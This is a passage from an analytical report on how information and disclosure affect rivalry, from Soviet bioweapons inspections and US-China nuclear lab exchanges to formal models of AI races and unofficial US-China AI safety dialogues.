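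Leitenberg and Zilinskas are more convincing on this point. Alibek inferred what the leaders knew from Soviet intelligence's failure to find proof, but leaders can believe something without proof. Both accounts may still be partly true, since the officials who expanded anthrax production may not have been the ones who sent the false summary after the visit. Soviet officials also had a long history of making accusations they knew were false. In congressional testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg describes a campaign of fabricated accusations of American germ warfare that ran from 1949 into the 1980s.

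The false summary does not seem to have persuaded Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president. In April 1992 he banned offensive biological research and ordered cuts in defensive work. But many of the officials who had run the programme kept their jobs.

### Why the visits stopped

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on further visits, starting with non-military sites. Western teams went to more Russian plants over the next two years, and Russian teams visited Western sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The process then broke down over access to Russia's military laboratories. The Russian defence ministry's position had hardly changed since 1990, when General Valentin Yevstigneyev told Alibek that no foreigner would enter them.

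Russia also refused to give a full account of the Soviet programme, which would have meant admitting to years of treaty violations and identifying the people responsible. Visits could not easily supply the missing information, because fermenters and aerosol chambers have legitimate uses, so the hosts could always offer an innocent explanation. Western governments had reasons not to push too hard. They wanted Yeltsin to stay in power, and they had to allow Russian visits in return, which made drug companies worry about their trade secrets.

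Alibek later told RFE/RL that Russia was still secretly developing biological weapons, and cited the closed laboratories as a reason for suspicion. Russian officials replied that they were doing only defensive research. Russia may have refused visitors to hide a weapons programme, but it may also have been embarrassed about an old one or following ordinary military secrecy. The visits had done little to reassure the Americans and British, who came home from the first one more certain that their hosts were lying.

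### What leaders notice about an adversary

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe about an adversary. He thought this was partly reasonable, because nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior theory. But an officer who is sure that the Americans have a secret programme can take an empty laboratory as a sign that they hide it well. The Soviet officers at Pine Bluff seem to have reasoned this way.

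Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, studied which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies rely on when they judge an adversary's intentions. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examined three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany, the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's as the Cold War ended. She used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to test three explanations:

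- Under the capabilities thesis, observers judge intentions from the adversary's weapons and forces.
- Under the behaviour thesis, they judge from costly actions, such as withdrawing troops or accepting a treaty that really binds.
- Under the selective attention thesis, the evidence they use depends on who they are, because individual biases and organisational interests decide which signs they find credible.

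Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and sometimes ignored costly signals in favour of more vivid but less costly information. *Summary and Implications*, the closing chapter of her later book, adds that intelligence organisations used the indicators that matched their expertise. Reagan, for example, came to trust Gorbachev largely through meeting him, while American intelligence analysts kept watching Soviet forces.

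Three cases are a small sample, and officials may cite a vivid impression to justify a view they hold for other reasons. Still, the Soviet team of 1991 behaved much as Yarhi-Milo would predict. The intelligence and army officers looked at the shapes of buildings, while the biologists looked for animals and talked for hours with the researchers at Pine Bluff.

Kalinin's summary is a different problem, because he had decided what the evidence would show before anyone collected it. Better or more vivid evidence can correct an honest misreading, but it would not have changed his summary. Countering it would have taken someone with direct access to Yeltsin, as the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had to Gorbachev when the defence industry wanted money for a Soviet Star Wars.

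### Guarding nuclear material in China

American and Chinese weapons scientists began meeting in the late 1970s. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the exchange, describes these contacts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited China's nuclear test site and returned with a request for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that Kennedy had ordered for American weapons in Europe. The US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it.

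By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Chinese warheads depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident at a single point. Hecker proposed an exchange covering general science, the protection of nuclear material and, in time, warhead safety. The State Department allowed only non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, because officials worried about espionage and about China's links with Pakistan and North Korea. The exchange therefore left out warhead safety, where American advice might have done most to prevent a nuclear accident.

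*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes meetings between scientists from three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and their counterparts from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. No officials took part, but both governments supervised the exchanges closely. Each side paid for its own share.

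The main project was a demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing, in the summer of 1998. It combined three ways of protecting nuclear material in a vault:

- Instruments measured the uranium or plutonium from outside its container, using the radiation it gives off.
- Software compared the measurements with the written accounts, so that a shortfall would show up.
- Sensors and entry controls raised an alarm if someone went in without permission.

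China provided the vault, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the United States provided the sensors, the alarm computer and the software. Chinese officials and nuclear managers came to see how the parts worked together.

The scientists also worked on methods for checking a nuclear test ban. They began comparing computer models that trace radioactive particles in the air back to their source. But when the Americans proposed in 1996 to record mining blasts in both countries, the institute that had conducted China's nuclear tests declined. It feared the data would let outsiders calculate the size of past Chinese explosions. The fear was reasonable, since American seismologists had in the 1980s used blasts of known size to study the rock around the Soviet test site.

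The clearest effects were on China's safeguards. Hecker credits five Chinese scientists who had trained at American laboratories before 1994 with laying the foundation of China's system for tracking nuclear material, first at two power stations. China had other reasons to build such a system, having joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, but the Americans taught its scientists how to build one.

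The exchange is harder to credit with changes in policy. In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from the weapons academy's main site to attend, and an academy representative said that their government had to listen to them too. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports that week, so it must have drafted them before the workshop.

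### The Cox Report

In 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox began to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. It then took up evidence an informant had given the CIA in 1995 that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead for submarine missiles. The committee concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

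In March the *New York Times* reported a theft at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and received an apology from the judge. Hecker nevertheless thinks Lee's security breaches were very serious.

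The laboratory exchange ended in the aftermath, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). American suspicion was probably not the only cause, since relations worsened in May 1999 when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The workshops and joint projects cannot have been the source of the W-88 information, because they began in 1996, after the informant had come forward. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, because Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since 1978. The exchange became impossible to defend in Congress whether or not it had leaked anything. The two countries held another joint demonstration near Beijing in 2005, this time through China's civilian nuclear agencies. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for a return to laboratory exchanges, beginning with less sensitive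 subjects.

### Learning, adaptation and the test ban

China joined several arms control agreements in these years. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, it supported extending the NPT indefinitely in 1995, signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and issued new rules on military exports in 1997. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked in *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996) whether such steps meant that Chinese leaders had changed how they thought about security.

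Johnston used "learning" to mean a change in basic beliefs about security, such as coming to think that a country can be safer if it limits its own weapons along with its rivals'. He used "adaptation" to mean a change of tactics while those beliefs stay the same. For example, a government that still sees security as a contest may sign a treaty because refusing has become embarrassing, or because the treaty binds others more. Chinese officials' warnings about AI today could likewise reflect either learning or adaptation.

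Johnston compared China's public positions with its strategists' writings and with what it would give up under each agreement. He found mostly adaptation. China preferred agreements that restricted other countries but not its own forces, and many of its strategists wanted a larger and more flexible arsenal. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, another 1996 article, he judged that China had the technical capacity to double or triple the size of its nuclear force. Whether it did so would depend on its arms control commitments, doctrine, resources and American decisions. He saw some signs of learning among a small group of Chinese arms control specialists who had regular contact with foreigners.

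The test ban is the hardest case for Johnston, because it did restrict China's own weapons. China had carried out fewer than fifty nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in test data. In *Social States* (2008), he argued that China signed mainly because it cared about its standing and did not want to be the country blocking a popular treaty. On this account, the consequences of refusing changed, but beliefs about security changed little.

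The timing supports this reading. In March 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would certainly sign the treaty, but only after a few more tests. China kept testing until July 1996. According to Hui Zhang, whose history of the programme Hecker cites, the tests of 1992 to 1996 helped China develop warheads small enough to put several on one missile. China signed after it had completed the tests it needed, but like the United States it never ratified the treaty.

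Washington approved the laboratory exchange only in July 1994, too late for it to explain the decision to sign. American technical information may still have made the decision easier to carry out. In October 1994 a Los Alamos scientist gave a talk at the Chinese weapons academy about keeping warheads reliable without testing them, and his hosts said they were planning something similar. A government that believes its scientists can maintain its weapons without explosive tests gives up less by accepting a ban. But the Chinese scientists were already following American, Russian and French work on the problem, so they might have reached the same view without the visit.

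## Formal models of AI races, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013 economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several models of a race for very powerful AI. Modellers set each player's aims themselves, whereas historians have to infer what a leader wanted. A modeller can then change only what the players know and work out whether they act differently. The earlier models cover what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities. Later ones cover the fear of disaster and how quickly one side can see the other stop.

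### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013. Each team in the model draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. If the AI isn't safe, a disaster hits everyone.

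A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the teams. When η = 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

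When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the lead is Δ and the leader chooses safety level s, the probability that its win avoids disaster. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s, where η measures the enmity between the teams. The laggard will therefore overtake if s is above Δ/η, so the leader has to keep s at or below that level to stay ahead. Between complete enemies (η = 1), a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

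Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later generalised this model. Their formulas for the case where the better performer always wins give these average risks of disaster between two complete enemies:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
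| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it cuts fewer. A strong team that knows only its own strength assumes its rival is probably weaker and takes care. If it then learns that the rival is just as strong, it has to hurry. Publishing every team's capability can therefore raise the danger, though in the table it does so only when capabilities vary widely.

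The condition in which nobody knows anything is rare in practice, because a government usually has some idea of how good its own laboratories are. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on what states know. The comparison that matters for disclosure is between the other two conditions.

### Decisiveness

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model the better performer always wins. Research also involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the weaker state a chance. If state i has capability x_i and safety s_i, its performance is k_i = x_i − s_i, and its chance of winning against state j is:

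Pr(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Its expected payoff is:

s_i · Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) · s_j · Pr(j wins)

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the winner is random, and as m grows, the race approaches the original model.

Decisiveness also determines how much a state gains by cutting corners. If two equally capable states know that they are equal, a small cut in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. Balancing that gain against the added danger gives each state a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if the result is above 1. With η at 0.9, the payoffs give:

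| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 56% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 78% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 96% |

Disclosing capabilities therefore reduces danger when rivals find they are far apart, because the laggard sees little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. It increases danger when they find they are close, because they cut safety to get ahead. If capabilities stay secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states, because a state that knows it is weak assumes it is behind, takes risks with safety, and sometimes wins the race.

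In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and private knowledge is riskier below that. As m falls from a high value, close rivals who can see each other soon become more careful, because cutting corners no longer gains them much. Weak states respond more slowly when they can't see their rivals.

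A decisiveness of 6 isn't extreme. At that level, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety against an equal, fully careful rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%, and giving up half raises it to about 95%. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, so the model can't show whether the United States and China would be safer if each knew exactly how far along the other was.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development and rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the programme became larger and more secret. By the same reasoning, a technical disclosure can make a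 race look more decisive. If a laboratory shows how reliably more computing power produces better AI, its rivals learn that extra effort will improve their own systems.

Two complications make disclosure look less reassuring. A losing AI programme also runs dangerous experiments, but the basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, and η is 0.9, states that know neither side's capabilities choose 45% less safety, because much of the benefit of their care goes to the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues also report that in a model of a race over time by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a larger gap between rivals increases the danger when enmity is high. If so, bitter rivals would not be reassured to learn that one of them is far ahead.

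### How well the model fits past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, including Sputnik and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 1957 the Soviet satellite publicly showed that the Soviet and American space programmes were close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite. Most countries that joined the treaty knew they were far behind and did not try to race. Both cases fit the model, although states had many other reasons to join the treaty.

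The other cases fit less well. South Africa avoided provoking a race by building its six nuclear weapons in secret, and Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as an example of secrecy between close rivals. But South Africa was far behind both superpowers in nuclear technology.

During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this rush. But by 1961 the United States knew it was well ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by the paper's figures it had built more than 1,000 by 1965. Khrushchev knew he was far behind, and in 1962 he sent missiles to Cuba. Neither government relaxed on learning that the gap was wide. However, the model describes inventing a new technology, which differs from building more missiles of an existing kind.

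The Manhattan Project also gives mixed evidence. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the project kept taking risks even when Germany was plainly going to lose.

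These models also leave out doubt about whether a disclosure is true. When a capability becomes public, every player knows exactly what it is, whereas a real state might exaggerate its progress in AI to frighten a rival into giving way, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. The players know from the start how much risk each level of safety carries, so they never learn anything new about the danger.

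### How bad a disaster has to look

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much two states must fear a disaster before they stop racing. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster, or pauses. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C. When C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

This differs from the older models, in which a disaster can't be worse than total defeat. It produces four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The ranges below come from their formulas, assuming the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (equivalent to a decisiveness of 10).

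| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

When two states are equally matched, each will pause if its rival pauses once C reaches 1.6, but will pause while its rival races only once C reaches 8.9. Between those values, the race is a stag hunt, so each state does best to match its rival. Lower stakes make a pause easier. For example, if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, a state will pause if its rival does at a C of about 0.8.

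The figures also show that the effect of disclosing a capability gap depends on how much the two sides already fear disaster. Suppose two states think they are equal and then learn that one is ahead by 0.2. If C is 3, they might have paused together before the news, but afterwards the laggard races while the leader pauses. If C is 5, the same news makes a joint pause the only stable outcome, because the leader now pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard fears disaster too much to exploit this.

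Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of disaster is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These show growing concern, but most of them required little of governments, and none indicates what value of C a president would act on. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, though that doesn't affect the algebra.

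A warning backed by technical evidence would probably change a leader's estimate of how likely a disaster is more than her estimate of how bad it would be. The model does not isolate that effect, because a state that takes more risk in the model also goes faster by the same amount. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about the danger as a subject for later work.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

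Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. He looks at the last stage of a race, when each side has to decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, S the loser's share of its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a disaster. The payoffs are:

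- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because an unsafe AGI harms both sides whoever deploys it. The term therefore cancels when a state compares the two lines, and the state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes the full value V, deployment costs 1 and there is a 70% chance that the AGI is safe. Each side will deploy once V passes about 1.4. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 5.7 if a disaster causes a loss of 10, or above 44 if it causes a loss of 100. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region" because both sides race there even though they expect to lose by it. In this model, evidence that a disaster would be worse than previously thought only widens the region.

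The conclusion assumes that a state's rival is certain to deploy an equally unsafe system, so waiting does not reduce the state's risk of disaster. If waiting might mean that nobody deploys, the disaster term no longer cancels, and fear can again restrain both sides. Tan acknowledges that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND found that cooperation could be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of winning, but he replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. If he is right about the last stage, risk information has to reach governments early, while each still thinks the other might stop.

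Tan also considers a state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The more this state fears disaster, the more it wants to deploy first. In the example above, with D at 10, a state that rates its own system 70% safe and its rival's 60% safe will deploy at any positive value of V. This gives states a reason, absent from the older models, to share safety methods or at least evidence of good ones. A state that learns its rival is just as careful no longer has this motive to hurry.

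### Seeing a rival stop

A state can learn from capability disclosures how advanced its rival's AI is, but to keep an agreement to stop racing, it also needs to know whether the rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly each side has to find this out. They model two companies, and only a footnote suggests that the results may apply to countries such as the United States and China.

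Both companies advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. A more advanced technology earns more and takes business from the rival, but going further risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The risk ends once both have stopped. If each can see the other perfectly, neither goes beyond the point where it would choose to stop if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

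If news of a stop arrives late, the company that stops first earns less while its rival keeps going, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs. With shorter delays, each still prefers to stop second, so both go somewhat past the safe point. Once monitoring is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

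In the paper's numerical example, disaster would come after one unit of time on average, and stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average monitoring delay is under 15 units. At that limit, the rival learns of the stop before disaster only about one time in sixteen. Stopping is still worthwhile because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as continuing to race. But the example assumes that both companies are rational and that each knows this.

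This changes if, as Fudenberg and Koh suppose, the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Two rational companies can then cooperate either by stopping together on an agreed date or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows.

Faster detection makes it easier for a company to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep. When detection is fast, a company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so each is tempted to carry on past the date, and if both wait, neither stops.

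In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational:

| Average delay before a stop is visible | What two rational companies can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Stop together on an agreed date, though racing is also stable |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | Only race |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Gain by stopping first |

Better monitoring therefore does harm before it does good, but only for a narrow range of beliefs. In this example, that happens when companies put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, companies can go straight from stopping on a date to stopping first. Below about 5%, even instant detection doesn't make stopping first worthwhile.

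Fudenberg and Koh describe the rival that never stops as crazy, but a government that did not believe in the danger would behave the same way. On that reading, which goes beyond their paper, evidence of risk that both sides accept would increase trust as well as fear, because each would have more reason to think that the other wants to stop.

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published a second model, in which companies can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop AI, and that AI is dangerous only when it is ahead of safety research. Companies can keep pace with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, or race ahead.

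The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits rise as its own capability grows, and β the rate at which they fall as its rival's capability grows. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last. Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but an unconditional race can't.

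This means the effect of sharing a safety method depends on what the method does. A technique that lowers the hazard of racing ahead can remove the rivals' reason to hold back, as it could with the illustrative payoffs used earlier for two states. But a method that speeds up safety research raises g, which favours pacing. With α at 2, β at 1 and a constant hazard of 0.6, both racing and pacing can last when safety research moves at half speed. At three-quarters speed, the unconditional race is no longer stable. Rivals could therefore reasonably share tools that speed up safety research and be more wary of sharing those that only make a reckless programme survivable.

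The model also covers progress that a company keeps hidden until it releases a product. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. Openness can't sustain pacing when racing is only slightly dangerous, and pacing can last despite secrecy when racing is very dangerous. Between these extremes, it matters how long progress stays hidden. In the half-speed case with a hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, pacing holds only if progress stays hidden for less than about 0.27 units of time, a fifth of the average wait for disaster once a company is past the safe point.

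For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh favour letting outside evaluators see unreleased systems. The older models were the basis for a warning against publishing capabilities, but in those models the players make one choice and can't respond to what they see afterwards. When they can respond, knowing a rival's capability also lets a state catch a breach early. A single disclosure of how close two states are could still make both hurry if neither expects further reports.

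### Simulation games

Some researchers study AI races by having people play them out in games instead of solving mathematical models. In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI, players act as governments and AI companies, decide what to build and negotiate. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of the game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They reported that races often made the simulated world less stable, and that players reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises also affected many games.

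Games are useful for finding moves that a model leaves out. A player can steal a rival's work, leak a secret, or lose an argument with an ally. Players also misunderstand each other, a possibility the equations exclude.

These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The players do not answer to voters or generals, and nobody dies if a player makes a mistake. Many take part because they already take AI risk seriously. The designers decide how dangerous the technology is and the facilitators judge what happens, so a lesson about racing may partly reflect the rules of the game. The published findings also rest on the facilitators' impressions.

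These sessions also did not isolate the effect of a disclosure. To do that, researchers would have to give some groups a technical fact, withhold it from otherwise similar groups and compare their decisions. The comparison would show how those players responded, but not how a real leadership would.

### Whether a state is a single player

Every model above treats each competitor as a single actor with one set of aims, although a state contains ministries, companies, armed services and parties that want different things. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that including every internal contest would make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. They also claim only to identify which outcomes would be stable given certain incentives, not to predict what either side will choose.

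Other modellers have relaxed the assumption a little. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, reasoning that democracies tend to try harder to avoid casualties in war. They find that a democracy facing an autocracy cuts its own safety in response to the autocracy's recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a rival that ignores its own interests. In both models, though, each competitor is still a single player, even if its aims are unusual.

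The reply is reasonable when the question is whether a disclosure could ever make a race more dangerous, since one example is enough to show that it could. It is less useful for predicting how a particular government will respond. The models with private information arguably still apply when officials suppress a report, because their leaders are in the same position as leaders who never received it. But they do not cover false reports, such as the summary that Soviet officials attached to their team's findings on American germ weapons in 1991, because a player in these models who learns a rival's capability always learns the truth.

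## Unofficial and first official US–China talks on AI, 2019 to 2025

The participants in the talks on AI that Americans and Chinese began in 2019 were mostly academics and retired officials, who then had to get their governments to listen to what they had learned. This step is missing from the race models, in which a state can act on a fact as soon as it learns it.

The longest-running of these talks grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. After a session on AI, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a regular dialogue on AI and national security to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The two teams first met that October. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the privately funded Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, held in neutral countries. The teams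 met online during the pandemic. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, said in January 2025 that he had led the American side for the previous couple of years.

### Memos on how AI fails

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI worked and how it could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, said in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that some people wanted to rush out military AI before it was ready, arguing that the other country didn't understand the dangers and would cut corners anyway. The memos showed that the other side did understand the dangers, and he thinks this helped counter that argument.

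Sheehan (2026) similarly argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that talks can build confidence in a rival's understanding even when nobody trusts its intentions. Someone who only pretends to take a danger seriously will find it hard to keep up the pretence through a day of technical questions.

In the worked example of two racing states, when the risk of disaster is 30%, a state should hold back only if it is at least about 58% confident that its rival will. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival understands the danger, that a rival who understands will hold back 80% of the time, and that one who doesn't will always race. Its confidence is then 40%, so it races. If the memos raise the 50% to 90%, its confidence rises to 72% and it can hold back. But if it thinks that even a rival who understands will hold back only half the time, its confidence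 can't exceed 50%, so it will race even if it is certain that the rival understands.

Nobody has published the memos, and Meserole did not name an official who changed a decision because of them. The memos also showed only what the experts in the room understood, not what their generals understood.

The two sides also played through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about AI accidents that could have happened to either country. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Schneider said that the games exposed misunderstandings, and that each side's choice of scenarios revealed what it feared most.

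A separate series of unofficial talks, which met in Thailand in May 2024, used similar exercises. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes one in which a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident. A former senior American official said this had persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough and that they needed to discuss testing. The group then drafted standards for investigating accidents. In a less successful discussion, a Chinese official suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough and, perhaps joking, said that a failure would mean one dead American.

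### Two glossaries and five red lines

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams' best-known product is a pair of glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and its Chinese companion. Each team wrote its own definitions so that readers could compare them, though people often call the pair a shared glossary. Neither is official. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk in February 2025 and each defined nine of them.

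Agreeing on definitions is slow, but a warning conveys little if the listener understands its words differently. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the Thailand series, found that the two sides had misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting national technology from foreigners as well as protecting users.

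The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading AI scientists. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists five meetings since October 2023, all convened by Safe AI Forum, an American organisation. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or mislead their makers about any of these abilities. In Shanghai in July 2025, they returned to AI that deceives people.

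The statements are not binding, though some of the scientists advise their governments. The statements are also weak evidence of wider agreement, because the people who attend such meetings already worry about AI. By 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, had counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. In Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass warned that without common aims the talks could become another forum for airing grievances. Officials from the two governments met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

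Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. In the ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, his delegation wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules and protested American restrictions on Chinese AI. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese delegation proposed joint research projects. The governments issued no joint statement.

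In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the delegations. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls on advanced chips.

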